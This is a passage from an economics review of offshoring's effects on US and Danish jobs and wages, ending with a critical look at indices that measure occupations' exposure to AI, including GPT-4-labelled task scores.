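| Bardhan and Kroll | US jobs in occupations where offshoring had begun or companies planned it | 11% | No date |
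| Kroll | US workers in at-risk white-collar occupations | 11.7% | No date |
| Blinder, first guess | US jobs that could move, by industry | 30–40% | Coming decades |
| Blinder, by occupation | US jobs that could move | 22–29% | A decade or two |

An estimate of how many jobs could be offshored is hard to prove wrong, because it is consistent with either 5% or 50% of those jobs leaving. But Blinder also had expectations that could turn out to be wrong. He thought service offshoring would grow from a minor phenomenon into a major one, perhaps a "new industrial revolution". He also compared his scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2004–2014 and found a rank correlation of almost exactly zero. He took this as a reason to be cautious about the projections, because highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau expected.

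### Counting the jobs that left

We can't tell whether Forrester's forecast came true, because there were no comprehensive data on how many US workers had lost their jobs to offshoring (Congressional Research Service, 2012). The only regular figures came from a government survey of large layoffs, which covered only firms with at least 50 employees that had laid off at least 50 people for 31 days or more. The survey also missed companies that expanded abroad instead of at home, since nobody lost a job.

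*Offshoring of Services* (2005), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared two very different counts of jobs lost to offshoring in 2004. The layoff survey attributed about 16,000 job losses to work moving abroad. Kate Bronfenbrenner and Stephanie Luce extrapolated from three months of media reports and other sources and estimated as many as 406,000. Forrester's forecast implied that roughly 260,000 service jobs a year would move abroad between 2004 and 2015. That looks far too high against the first count but reasonable against the second, though both counts also include manufacturing.

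Total employment figures don't show whether the forecast was right either. GAO reported that from the end of 2001 US employers shed an average of 7.64 million jobs a quarter and created 7.77 million. Forrester's forecast of all the jobs that would move offshore by 2015 was less than half of one quarter's losses. Even if it was exactly right, those losses could barely show in the national figures, so researchers had to compare occupations.

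*Offshoring in the Service Sector* (2004), in the Kansas City Fed's *Economic Review*, found that the occupations on Bardhan and Kroll's at-risk list lost 1.5% of their jobs between 2000 and 2002, compared with 0.3% for other service occupations. This early comparison seemed to support the warnings, but those two years included a recession and the end of the dot-com boom, so programmers would have lost work even if no company had sent jobs to India.

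### Ten years of job growth

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, tested Blinder's scores over a much longer period. He matched the scores for 414 occupations to employment figures from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Over the decade after Blinder's 2007 working paper, employment in the most offshorable occupations grew no faster or slower than in the least offshorable ones.

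Ozimek checked the result in several ways. Blinder had not ranked the jobs he considered impossible to move, so Ozimek gave them all a score of 25, then tried leaving them out. He ran the comparison both weighting occupations by size and weighting them equally. Because the two sources used different occupation codes, he sometimes had to average several of Blinder's scores, so he also tried dropping the cases where those scores differed. No version showed a statistically significant relationship. Blinder had doubted the Bureau's projections because they bore no relation to his scores, but they turned out to be right on that point.

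The scores did predict growth in working from home, which increased most in the occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable. This relationship was highly significant in every version of the analysis. Ozimek concluded that better technology had led firms to hire remote workers within the US instead of sending the work abroad.

That reading of the trend is fair, but it overstates the shift. The share of workers who worked at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to only 5.2% in 2017. Even if all of those people had held offshorable jobs, they would have filled less than a quarter of the jobs on Blinder's strictest count. Ozimek points out that the census question misses people who work remotely only some of the time or from somewhere other than home. In a 2019 survey commissioned by Upwork and the Freelancers Union, 9.5% of workers did all their work remotely and another 26.6% did some of it.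 Still, most offshorable jobs in that decade probably stayed in American offices or factories.

Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* reproduces a tally by occupation that Ben Casselman of the *New York Times* reported. Ozimek had data for 26 occupations Blinder called highly offshorable. Of these, 15, including actuaries, gained jobs over the decade, and 11, including data entry workers, lost them. Together the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next category down, which Blinder called offshorable, gained more than 1.5 million.

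Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace where companies hire remote freelancers, so his employer stood to gain from the conclusion that remote work was growing and harmless to Americans. This matters mainly for his evidence from Upwork itself, since anyone can repeat the main test with Blinder's published scores and public data. He reports that American clients on the site hire more freelancers from the US than from any other country, but they could still hire most of their freelancers from abroad. Upwork's data may also miss large-scale offshoring, because a bank that wanted to move a call centre with 500 staff would be more likely to approach an outsourcing company than to advertise for freelancers.

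Blinder admitted to the *New York Times*, in remarks that the magazine Governing reprinted, that he had "missed the boat" in thinking that the gap in labour costs would push work "to India rather than to South Dakota". He added that people worrying about offshoring at the time had not thought much about the other costs of moving work. His explanation fits Ozimek's suspicion that many people in these occupations had moved to satellite offices or outside contractors. It doesn't undermine the scores, because Blinder had been wrong about where employers would send the work, and his three questions about location were never designed to predict that.

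### What the job figures could hide

Offshoring could have reduced employment at home despite Ozimek's result, because an occupation can grow while much of its work goes abroad. Suppose American companies need 100 programmers, demand for software rises by half, and they send a fifth of the work to India. They now employ 120 programmers at home, 20% more than before. Without offshoring, the occupation might have grown by 50%, or by less if cheaper programming was part of the reason demand rose. Job growth alone isn't enough to tell which is true, or whether data entry shrank because of offshoring or better software.

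The average also hides variation between occupations. The 11 highly offshorable occupations that shrank must have lost more than the combined figure shows, because gains in the other 15 offset part of their losses. The second category is even more varied. It includes software engineers, machinists and assembly workers, so rapid hiring of software engineers could have hidden heavy losses in factory jobs.

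The top category may have done worse than the second. The top category held 8.2 million jobs in 2004, so a loss of just under 200,000 would be about 2%, whereas a gain of 1.5 million would be about 7% of the second category. The comparison is rough because the 26 occupations may not cover the whole top category, and a few large clerical occupations could easily account for the difference. Still, it is a reason not to treat the flat trend line across 414 occupations as proof that the highest scores had no predictive value.

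The test could also easily have missed an effect as small as the one Forrester predicted. A loss of 6–7% over a dozen years is small compared with other changes in occupational employment. For 2004–2014, the Bureau projected changes in large occupations ranging from a 36% fall for file clerks and sewing machine operators to growth of more than 50% for home health aides. The retrospective is much better evidence against mass job losses, which many people thought Blinder was predicting, than against Forrester's more limited forecast.

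The census data end in 2017, before the pandemic and before the end of the two decades Blinder allowed. Some employers have since moved more work abroad. Texas Public Radio's *Offshoring is now affecting ‘middle class or upper middle class jobs’* (2023) reported that about 7% of senior managers in an Atlanta Fed survey said they were doing so because of remote work. Call centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to industry figures that Fortune cited, although those workers serve customers in many countries.

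### How many teleworkable jobs might go abroad

The pandemic revived the worry about offshoring, because people who had shown they could work from home could perhaps be replaced by someone abroad. Jonathan Dingel, co-author of the telework measure, studied this possibility with the trade economist Richard Baldwin. In *Telemigration and development*, Baldwin and Dingel (2021) define a telemigrant as someone who works from home in one country for an employer in another. They tried to estimate how many more telemigrants there would be if distance mattered less.

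They did not simply count teleworkable jobs, because that would assume foreign workers were available and just as suitable. English, persuasion and social perceptiveness matter more in teleworkable occupations than in others. O*NET, for example, rates the importance of English for public relations specialists at 4.96 out of 5, so an otherwise well-qualified person in Hanoi may not be a good substitute for one in Seattle.

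Instead they started from existing trade and used a gravity equation, the standard tool for predicting trade between two countries. It predicts more trade between larger economies and less between distant ones. They estimated it on trade in services among the G20 countries from 2005 to 2019, allowing for time zones, shared language, colonial ties and similar legal systems. They focused on "other business services", the category closest to remote office work, and found a distance elasticity of −0.707. In other words, if nothing else changes:

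new exports ÷ old exports = (new distance ÷ old distance)^−0.707

The effect of distance had barely weakened over those years, so they imagined a sudden change in which one pair of countries became 25% closer and all the others stayed where they were. For a company in Palo Alto, that would put Bangalore roughly where Taipei is. They calculated that exports would rise by about 18%.

To convert money into jobs, Baldwin and Dingel treated all payments for these imports as wages and divided them by what an IT worker earns in each country. The US bought about $11 billion of other business services from India in 2019, which works out at 2.38 million Indian jobs. An 18% increase would add about 420,000. China, Brazil and Canada would each gain fewer than 70,000. Their main question was whether such jobs could transform poorer economies, and they concluded that the gain would be too small to transform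 India's, which has a labour force of around half a billion.

The 18% figure comes from a shortcut, multiplying 25% by 0.707. The equation itself gives about 23%, or some 540,000 jobs in India. The difference does not affect their conclusion, but two other issues matter more. The starting figure leaves out much of the programming that Indian companies do for American clients, because trade statistics record computer services separately. And India's exports of other business services to the world grew by 12% a year between 2005 and 2019. At that rate they would rise by 23% in less than two years without any change in distance. The calculation isolates the effect of one barrier to trade, so it is not a forecast of how much work will leave.

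The starting estimates for India, Brazil, China and Canada add up to about 3.3 million foreign jobs serving American customers in 2019, close to the number of US jobs that Forrester expected to move by 2015. This doesn't show that Forrester was right, because many of the foreign jobs never existed in the US, and treating every dollar as wages overstates their number. But a large offshore workforce is compatible with Ozimek's finding that offshorable occupations in the US grew as fast as others.

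Baldwin and Dingel were not sure that the gravity equation was the right tool. Its usual form has no tipping points, so a modest fall in the cost of trade always produces a modest rise in trade. So they built a second model in which rich countries have a large productivity advantage in a few sophisticated services, such as finance and engineering, and a smaller advantage that is similar across nearly everything else. They suggest this pattern could arise because most services change slowly, giving other countries time to catch up.

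In such a world, a small change in the cost of working at a distance can have a large effect. Suppose foreign workers earn 40% of American wages and take twice as long over almost every service task. Their work costs 80% as much as an American's before the cost of distance is added. If distance adds 30%, the total is 104% and the work stays in the US. If it adds only 20%, the total is 96% and almost all of the work becomes cheaper abroad at once. Wages would then adjust and keep some of the work at home, but exports from poorer countries would still grow much more than exports from rich ones. Even if hardly any work moved for years, it might still move later. Baldwin and Dingel offer no direct evidence that productivity follows this pattern, though they note little evidence for the standard assumption either.

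## Estimates of what offshoring did to jobs and wages

IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs*, a survey of the research, gives the example of a British bank that moves 500 back-office jobs to India. The number of jobs in Britain does not necessarily fall by 500. Firms that supplied the back office may also lose work. But if the move lowers the bank's costs, the bank may grow and hire others in Britain, and its customers may spend their savings on things that British workers make.

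Economists have estimated the effects of offshoring by comparing industries, occupations and firms that were more and less exposed to it, because nobody can observe how many jobs Britain would have had if the bank had stayed. They have mostly found small effects on total employment and average pay, but large losses for some of the people who had to change jobs.

### The trading-tasks model

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, worked out how offshoring could even raise the wages of the workers whose tasks leave. They treat making a product as a series of tasks. Foreign workers earn less, but doing a task at a distance takes more labour, and how much more depends on the task. A firm sends the easiest tasks abroad first and continues until the extra labour uses up the saving in wages:

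w = w* × β × t(I)

Here w is the home wage, w* is the foreign wage, I is the share of tasks that firms do abroad, and β × t(I) is the number of foreign hours needed to replace one home hour on the last task to move. A general improvement in communications lowers β, which makes every task cheaper to do abroad.

Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each of which takes one hour at home, and workers earn $30 an hour at home and $10 abroad. The easiest task to move takes 1.5 hours abroad, the next takes 2, and each one after that takes half an hour more than the one before. The firm sends three tasks abroad for $60. The fourth would cost $30 in either place, so it stays. The seven tasks at home cost $210, for a total of $270.

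Then better communications cut the foreign hours needed for every task by a fifth. The fourth and fifth tasks now cost $24 and $28 abroad, so the firm moves them too, and the total cost falls to $250. Each unit needs five hours of home labour instead of seven. To keep all its home workers busy, the firm would have to sell 40% more, and a 7% cut in costs is unlikely to raise sales that much. Some of the home workers will probably have to find work elsewhere.

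But $12 of the $20 saving comes from the three tasks already done abroad, so the firm saves that money without displacing anyone. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call the resulting boost to wages the *productivity effect*. If the product still sells for $270 and labour is the only cost, each unit now earns a profit of $20. Firms expand and compete for workers in the home country until the profit disappears, which happens at a wage of $34.50. By then a sixth task has moved abroad, and workers in the home country earn 15% more than before.

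Two other effects can shrink this gain or reverse it. The *labour-supply effect* arises because displaced workers have to fit into the tasks that remain. If they work alongside a fixed number of engineers and managers, each additional worker adds less, and wages fall. The *relative-price effect* arises in large countries, where the extra output of labour-intensive industries pushes down the price of what they sell. In the example, the product would no longer fetch $270. Together the three effects give the change in the low-skilled wage:

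ŵ = −Ω̂ + μ₁p̂ − μ₂ × dI/(1 − I)

The hats mean percentage changes. Ω is the cost of all the low-skilled tasks as a fraction of what they would cost if firms did them all at home, which was 0.9 in the example before communications improved. p is the relative price of labour-intensive goods, and dI/(1 − I) is the share of the remaining home tasks that firms now move abroad. The two μ terms measure how strongly wages respond.

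For a small country that makes a single product, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg reduce this to a simpler formula:

ŵ = [ηγ − (1 − θ)/σ] × dI/(1 − I)

Here γ is the share of the low-skilled wage bill that firms already pay abroad, and η measures how steeply the cost of distance rises from one task to the next. Low-skilled labour makes up a share θ of all costs, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute it for skilled labour. If η and σ are both 1 and θ is one half, wages rise only if more than half of the low-skilled wage bill already goes abroad. In the example, γ started at 22%, so moving each 1% of the remaining home tasks abroad would lower wages by about 0.28%. When no tasks have moved yet, γ is zero, and moving the first ones always lowers wages.

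The productivity effect therefore depends on how much work has already moved abroad and on whether the new technology makes that work cheaper too. An invention that made medical scans easy to read from abroad, but did nothing for the call centres already there, would displace radiologists without producing the saving that raises wages.

The model also can't show how many people offshoring would leave unemployed, or for how long, because Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg assume that everyone who loses a task finds another at the going wage. They admit that they don't know how large the three effects are, partly because trade statistics record the full value of what crosses a border rather than the value each country adds.

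### Effects on total employment

*Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?* (Amiti and Wei, 2009) looked for job losses in US manufacturing between 1992 and 2000, as manufacturers bought more of their finance, computing and business services from abroad. Amiti and Wei had no figures for how much of each service an industry imported, so they estimated it by multiplying the service's share of the industry's inputs by the share of that service that the country as a whole imported. In 2000, for example, business services made up 12% of manufacturers' inputs and the US imported 2.2% of its business services, which gives an estimate that imported business services were about 0.3% of inputs. Across five kinds of service, the average offshored share of inputs rose from 0.18% in 1992 to 0.29% in 2000.

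They then tested whether employment grew more slowly in industries where this share rose faster, allowing for wages, imported materials and each industry's own trend. A struggling industry might lay people off and buy cheaper foreign services at the same time, which would make offshoring appear to have caused the layoffs when it hadn't. To reduce this problem, they also ran versions of the test that used earlier values of the data to predict offshoring.

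They found that service offshoring had cut manufacturing employment by about 0.4%, or roughly 70,000 jobs, when they divided manufacturing into 450 industries, but they found no significant effect when they divided it into only 96. They concluded that America's flexible labour market had allowed growth in some narrow industries to make up for losses in similar ones.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Amiti and Wei could measure offshoring only for the 96 broad industries, so they gave every narrow industry within a group the same figure. The estimates for the 96 industries were also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one they found among the 450 narrow industries. Either way, the loss was small, as expected given that the offshored share of inputs rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

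Amiti and Wei's other work fits the idea that savings from offshoring create some jobs. *Service Offshoring and Productivity* (2006) attributed about 10% of the growth in US manufacturing's labour productivity over the same years to service offshoring. That estimate deserves some caution because it is surprisingly large for services that made up 0.3% of inputs. *Fear of Service Outsourcing* found that British sectors that outsourced more services did not have slower job growth.

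Studies of other rich countries have found effects in the same direction. One of the main studies that IZA World of Labor cites estimates that a 1% increase in offshoring reduces employment by 0.15% within a manufacturing sector and by 0.08% within a service sector. Such estimates leave out jobs that offshoring creates or destroys in other sectors, including at the offshoring firm's suppliers and customers.

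Job losses are clearer in data on individual firms. *The Wage Effects of Offshoring* (Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2013) linked nearly all Danish workers to their employers and to each firm's imports and exports from 1995 to 2006. It covered manufacturers, most with at least 50 employees, and counted imports as offshoring when they were in the same product category as the firm's own sales. A firm that starts importing such goods may be replacing something its own workers used to make.

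In the raw data, Danish firms that offshored more also employed more people. This doesn't show that offshoring creates jobs, because a firm with a popular product will both hire more and import more. Hummels and colleagues therefore needed changes in imports that were unrelated to how well the firm was doing. They used the fact that Danish firms rarely buy the same inputs from the same countries. If only one Danish firm buys titanium hinges from Japan, a change in Japanese hinge exports to the rest of the world, or in the cost of shipping them, affects that firm but not the others.

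The result reversed when the estimate relied on these outside changes. A 10% increase in offshoring reduced a firm's employment by about 1%, mainly among workers without higher education. Sales and profits rose, and the firms became more productive, as Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's theory would suggest, but they did not expand enough to keep all their workers. This is convincing evidence that offshoring displaced workers from particular firms, but it doesn't measure how many jobs Denmark lost, because some of them moved to other Danish employers.

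### What happened to the people who moved

For years, economists looked for wage losses from offshoring by comparing industries. Avraham Ebenstein, Ann Harrison, Margaret McMillan and Shannon Phillips argued that this missed the losses of people who left manufacturing for worse-paid jobs elsewhere, so they measured exposure by occupation. Suppose 40% of the people in an occupation work in an industry with an offshoring score of 10, and the rest work in industries with a score of zero. The occupation's exposure is then 4, and this figure applies to everyone in it, including those whose employer offshores no work.

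According to IZA World of Labor, offshoring had no negative effect on wages when exposure was measured by industry, but a sizeable one when it was measured by occupation. Measuring by industry can miss workers such as a hospital bookkeeper, whose wages may fall when factories offshore their accounting because the factories' former bookkeepers apply for the same jobs.

Ebenstein and his co-authors studied imports of manufactured goods and employment at American companies' foreign affiliates. Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A sorted tale of globalization*, studied services, focusing on white-collar Americans who had begun to compete with educated but low-paid workers in China and India. US firms report in official surveys which types of service they buy from abroad, and these types correspond fairly well to occupations. Liu and Trefler matched the trade figures to people interviewed for the Current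 Population Survey in two successive Marches between 1996 and 2007. This let them track what happened to individuals as well as how many people each occupation employed.

They separated people who moved to a better-paying occupation from those who moved to a worse-paying one. They estimate that over ten years, rising service imports from China and India raised the share who moved down from 21% to 28% and the share who moved up from 17% to 23%. The imports may also have raised the white-collar unemployment rate from 3.0% to 3.5%, but that estimate is imprecise. Growth in service exports offset part of these effects.

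Liu and Trefler reported only very small effects on switching and earnings in a 2008 paper, but withdrew those conclusions in a draft of their later study, *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2017). In that draft, they also compared their results with those of Ebenstein and his co-authors, who had found much the same pattern. Hummels and colleagues found something similar in Denmark when they followed everyone a firm had employed before it increased its offshoring, including those who later left.

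| Study | Average effect | Workers who left or switched |
|---|---|---|
| Ebenstein and co-authors (US, mostly goods) | Wages down 1.1%, or 2.0% in the most routine occupations | Wages down 12–17% for those who changed occupation |
| Liu and Trefler (US, services) | White-collar earnings down 1% | Earnings down 15% for those who moved to a worse-paying occupation and 47% for those who became unemployed |
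| Hummels and colleagues (Denmark, goods, if a firm doubles its offshoring) | Low-skilled workers lose 4–12% of a year's pay; high-skilled workers range from a 1% loss to a 5% gain | Workers of both skill levels lose more than half a year's pay |

The Danish figures add up gains and losses over five years, so they are not comparable with the American ones. A loss of 12% of a year's pay over five years averages 2.4% a year.

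Some people can lose a lot even when the average effect is small. If seven more people in every hundred move to a worse occupation and each loses 15% of their earnings, average earnings across the hundred fall by only about 1%. Others may gain, as some of those who moved up presumably did, which would bring the average effect even closer to zero.

The estimates for people who moved are less reliable than the averages, because those people may differ from the rest. In Denmark, the low-skilled workers who left in the year offshoring increased were younger and less experienced, and earned 3.7% less than the typical low-skilled worker, and some would have left anyway. Ebenstein and his co-authors found the 12–17% loss only when they used instruments to isolate outside changes in offshoring, and a simpler comparison showed no effect. Liu and Trefler found large losses with both methods, so their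 estimates are somewhat easier to trust.

How much these losses matter also depends on why some occupations pay more. A worker who loses a job in one of them loses the whole premium if anyone could do the work, but loses less if the occupation pays more because more capable people choose it, since workers take much of their ability with them. Liu and Trefler found signs of the second explanation and suggest that governments should help workers find jobs that suit them rather than protect particular occupations. But Hummels and three co-authors found in a related study that Danish workers who lost jobs to offshoring took longer to find new ones than those who lost theirs in other mass layoffs, perhaps because their skills had lost value at other Danish firms too.

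### Skill and routine work

Low-skilled workers generally fared worse. Among Danish workers who stayed with the same firm, doubling the firm's offshoring lowered low-skilled wages by about 2% and raised high-skilled wages by about 3%. Exports raised both by around 5%, so a low-skilled worker's wage could still rise if the firm's foreign sales grew fast enough. Hummels and colleagues calculated that the combined changes in trade in a given year raised wages for 44% of low-skilled workers and lowered them for 56%.

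The evidence on services is similar but thinner. According to Liu and Trefler's literature review, Rosario Crinò found that service imports increased US demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones in tradable sectors. Crinò also found that offshoring lowered the wages people earned after losing a job. In Britain, Ingo Geishecker and Holger Görg found that offshoring raised skilled wages and lowered unskilled ones. Chiara Criscuolo and Luis Garicano found that service imports raised both wages and employment in British occupations that require a licence. This suggests that cheaper foreign help may make workers more valuable when foreigners can't legally do their jobs.

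Offshoring hurt Danes in routine occupations more than equally educated Danes in other occupations. Danish workers whose jobs drew on mathematics, social science or communication gained, while those who relied on natural science and engineering did no better than average. IZA World of Labor reports that offshoring in the US moved native-born manufacturing workers towards tasks that needed more communication and thought, with no measurable effect on how many of them had jobs.

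This can be consistent with Blinder and Krueger's finding that routine jobs were no more offshorable than others. Blinder and Krueger assessed whether jobs of every kind could be moved abroad, while Hummels and colleagues studied how imported goods affected manufacturing workers. Even if routine work was no easier to move on average, routine workers could still have been hurt more where firms did move it, particularly in factories.

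### Offshorable jobs and offshored jobs

Blinder and Krueger also found no systematic link between holding an offshorable job and either wages or layoffs. People with more education held slightly more of the offshorable jobs, which is another reason not to assume that these are poor jobs that are disappearing.

This result is not directly comparable with the losses in Denmark and among white-collar Americans, because Blinder and Krueger compared jobs by whether the work could move. The studies by Ebenstein, Liu, Trefler, Hummels and their co-authors used records of trade or foreign employment to compare workers by how much work had actually moved. Most offshorable work was still in the US when Blinder and Krueger ran their survey in 2008. If only a few people in offshorable jobs had faced foreign competition, the average for the whole group would barely have changed.

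Their test could also have missed a modest effect, because a survey of about 2,500 people contains few layoffs in any one kind of job and pay reflects many things besides foreign competition. The test does rule out the simplest worry, that being offshorable is enough to hold down a person's wages. Together with Ozimek's finding that offshorable occupations grew as fast as others, this suggests that these scores were poor predictors of harm, even though actual offshoring hurt some workers badly.

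### Well-paid remote work since 2020

The pandemic gave employers a reason to reconsider which jobs could move overseas. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Bloom estimated in 2023 that around 15% of US service support jobs, such as software development and customer service, could move overseas within a decade. Anna Stansbury of MIT had told the magazine that many companies had not yet offshored most of the jobs that require higher education, and that they could save a lot of money by offshoring those that could be done remotely.

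In Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), Zanele Munyikwa, Lisa Simon, Aaron Sojourner and Elton Mykerezi looked for signs of such a shift at US-based companies with more than 50 employees. They used headcounts that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates from professional profiles that people post online. At the companies that employed people both in the US and abroad, the foreign workforce grew by 32% between 2019 and 2024, and the US workforce grew by 16.7%.

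The gap appeared only in jobs that suit remote work. The team ranked roles by the share of recent job advertisements offering it, and divided them at the median:

| Type of role | Growth abroad, 2019–2024 | Growth in the US, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More suited to remote work | 48.7% | 34.2% |
| Less suited to remote work | 28.6% | 28.9% |

Many of the roles growing fastest abroad were well paid. Outside the US, these companies increased their employment of economists by 88%, software engineers by 78% and data scientists by 74%. Their headcount grew by 79% in Pakistan and 63% in India, compared with 24% in the UK. Cost seems to matter, because for each 10% that foreign pay was below US pay for the same role, employment grew 13.1 percentage points faster abroad than in the US.

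These patterns would make sense if companies had learned during the pandemic that a remote colleague could live anywhere, but they don't show how many Americans lost work as a result. A consulting firm might hire in Mumbai to serve Indian clients, and Munyikwa and her co-authors point out that such growth can create supporting jobs in the US. They mention that Salesforce announced a large layoff in the San Francisco Bay Area after five years of shifting its workforce abroad. Even in that case, headcounts alone wouldn't show that the workers abroad replaced those laid off.

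The team measured remote work using recent job advertisements from around the world, so a company that had already decided to hire in India might have advertised those posts as remote. In that case, offshoring would have made the role look suited to remote work, rather than its suitability for remote work leading to offshoring. A measure built from descriptions of occupations, such as Blinder's scores or Dingel and Neiman's classification, would give a cleaner test.

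The overall shift was also gradual. Foreign workers rose from about 27.3% of these companies' staff in 2017 to just over 30% in 2024, and the rise slowed after mid-2022. With the same total headcount and the foreign share still at its 2017 level, the companies would have employed about 4% more people in the US. That calculation probably overstates the loss, because it counts every job serving a foreign customer as one an American could have had and leaves out any growth that cheaper foreign labour made possible.

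The newer figures don't overturn the earlier finding that offshoring has little effect on total employment, since jobs suited to remote work grew faster than other jobs even within the US. The figures do weaken the claim that remote-capable work is no more likely than other work to go abroad, since these companies expanded it fastest there. They also suggest that future losses may fall on better-paid people than before. Danes with degrees who left a firm as it offshored lost about as much as their less educated colleagues. Revelio's headcounts don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether American software engineers have had the same experience.

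## Measures of which jobs are exposed to AI

Economists found clear losses from offshoring once they measured which work had moved rather than which work could move. Researchers who study AI started with what could happen, as Blinder had, because until recently they had few records of what people used AI for. Their exposure indices account for what the work involves, which the telework and offshorability measures mostly leave out. But most of the newer indices also score work lower if it is done by hand or in person, so part of any match between AI exposure and telework comes from how researchers built the index.

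### The first indices

According to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), Frey and Osborne made their 2013 estimates by having experts label the occupations they felt sure about, then using a statistical model to estimate the potential for automation in the rest from those labels. Each score applies to a whole occupation and is meant to measure automation, not assistance.

Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks. An occupation scored high if inventors had patented ways of doing its tasks. He scored exposure to software, robots and AI separately, so an occupation could score high for robots and low for AI.

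Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their measure of exposure on the abilities that jobs require instead of on tasks. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026), they asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to those abilities. They needed no rule about where the work takes place. Manual jobs presumably score low anyway, because an application such as language modelling has little to do with physical strength.

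Neither Webb's scores nor Felten's show whether AI would replace a worker or help one. The two sets of scores also differ on which jobs are exposed. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between them, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

### Rating tasks by the time AI could save

Eloundou and colleagues built the index that many later researchers have used or adapted. They defined a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs to do it at the same quality. They considered the quality the same if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. GPT-4 labelled 19,265 O*NET tasks, while human raters mainly labelled 2,087 broader work activities that O*NET links to those tasks.

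| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Cleaning or repairing equipment |
| E1 | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Translating text |
| E2 | A chatbot alone could not, but software built around the model could | Negotiating a contract |

The team gave tasks that needed image tools a label of their own, E3, but counted them as E2 in the analysis. Their main score for an occupation, β, gives E2 tasks half the weight of E1 tasks, because someone would have to invest in the extra software first:

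β = share of tasks labelled E1 + ½ × share of tasks labelled E2

They also report a lower bound, α, which leaves out E2 tasks, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts them in full.

Court reporters, who make the official record of what people say in court, have one of the highest scores. GPT-4's labels gave them an α of 92.9% and a β of 96.4%. Those figures fit an occupation with 14 tasks, of which 13 are E1 and one is E2:

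- α = 13 ÷ 14 = 92.9%
- β = (13 + ½) ÷ 14 = 96.4%
- ζ = 14 ÷ 14 = 100%

This calculation weights all tasks equally. In much of its other analysis, the team gave tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones.

A β of 96.4% for court reporters means that nearly every task might take half as long, perhaps with the reporter still doing all of them. It does not mean that AI could do 96.4% of the job. The index deliberately does not separate assistance from automation, but the two may overlap more than the definition suggests. When the team checked some labels themselves, they found that a model could do the core of the work, or nearly all of it, in most of the tasks it could speed up this much.

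The labels for single tasks are not very reliable. People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but both used E1 for only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The correlation between their E1 labels was 0.22. For β it was 0.59, and the two sets of scores agreed more closely still when the team averaged them over whole occupations. The human raters had reviewed a lot of output from OpenAI's models, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations.

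The instructions to raters make location affect the score. Raters had to imagine a worker with a laptop and common accessories such as a microphone, but no other physical tools except computer equipment mentioned in the task. They also had to label a task E0 (no exposure) if it needed a lot of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration. All 34 occupations with no exposed tasks on any of the measures are physical, including dishwashers, stonemasons and professional athletes.

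That rule is sensible for a chatbot, which can't do physical work. But β and telework measures both rule out many of the same jobs because they involve physical work, so a high correlation between the two would not be independent evidence that AI is better at remote work.

A computer-based task can still get E0 in this index if a language model doesn't help much with it, whereas Karpathy's instructions guaranteed a high score to any job that a person could do from a home office. Occupations that depend on writing and programming scored higher, and those that depend on science and critical thinking scored lower. The index therefore separates some remote-capable jobs from others, though it is based on the abilities of 2023 models.

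The human raters also applied the rule unevenly. O*NET links casino cashiers and online merchants to the same activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, although the cashier deals with customers in person and the merchant works on a computer. Raters mostly didn't know which occupation the activity belonged to. The team later collected more labels where raters disagreed a lot. Even so, barbers scored fairly high on exposure, because the index does not weight tasks by their importance to the job.

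### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, repeated the exercise with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They updated the instructions to describe a current AI agent that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts. They also gave the models news reports, research abstracts and O*NET data on working conditions, and had them break each task into steps. Each task's label depended on the step that takes most of the worker's time.

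Most of the new models labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had in 2023. The big difference was in tasks that need extra software or image tools. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in that class, and the new models put only 12–24% there. How many workers count as exposed therefore depends on how much weight those tasks get. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5:

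| Weight on tasks that need extra software or image tools | GPT-4's 2023 labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 labels, changing the weight alone moves the total from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. That is true of a measure of the present, but evidence could help set the weight for a forecast. Researchers could check how much of the software that raters imagined in 2023 had been built by 2026. Some of it is now standard. For example, looking up current facts online required extra software under the 2023 instructions, but the 2026 instructions treat it as something the agent can already do.

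The totals also depend on what the models read before answering. Without the extra documents, working conditions and step-by-step instructions, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 instead of 39.0 million. The team also released a version that combines the models' ratings to fit records of Claude use. Its total is 30.1 million, largely because the fitting gave half the weight to the model with the lowest scores.

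The ranking of occupations is more stable. At half weight, the version fitted to Claude use has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 index. But the correlation falls to 0.54 if only E1 tasks count, so even the ranking depends partly on hypothetical software.

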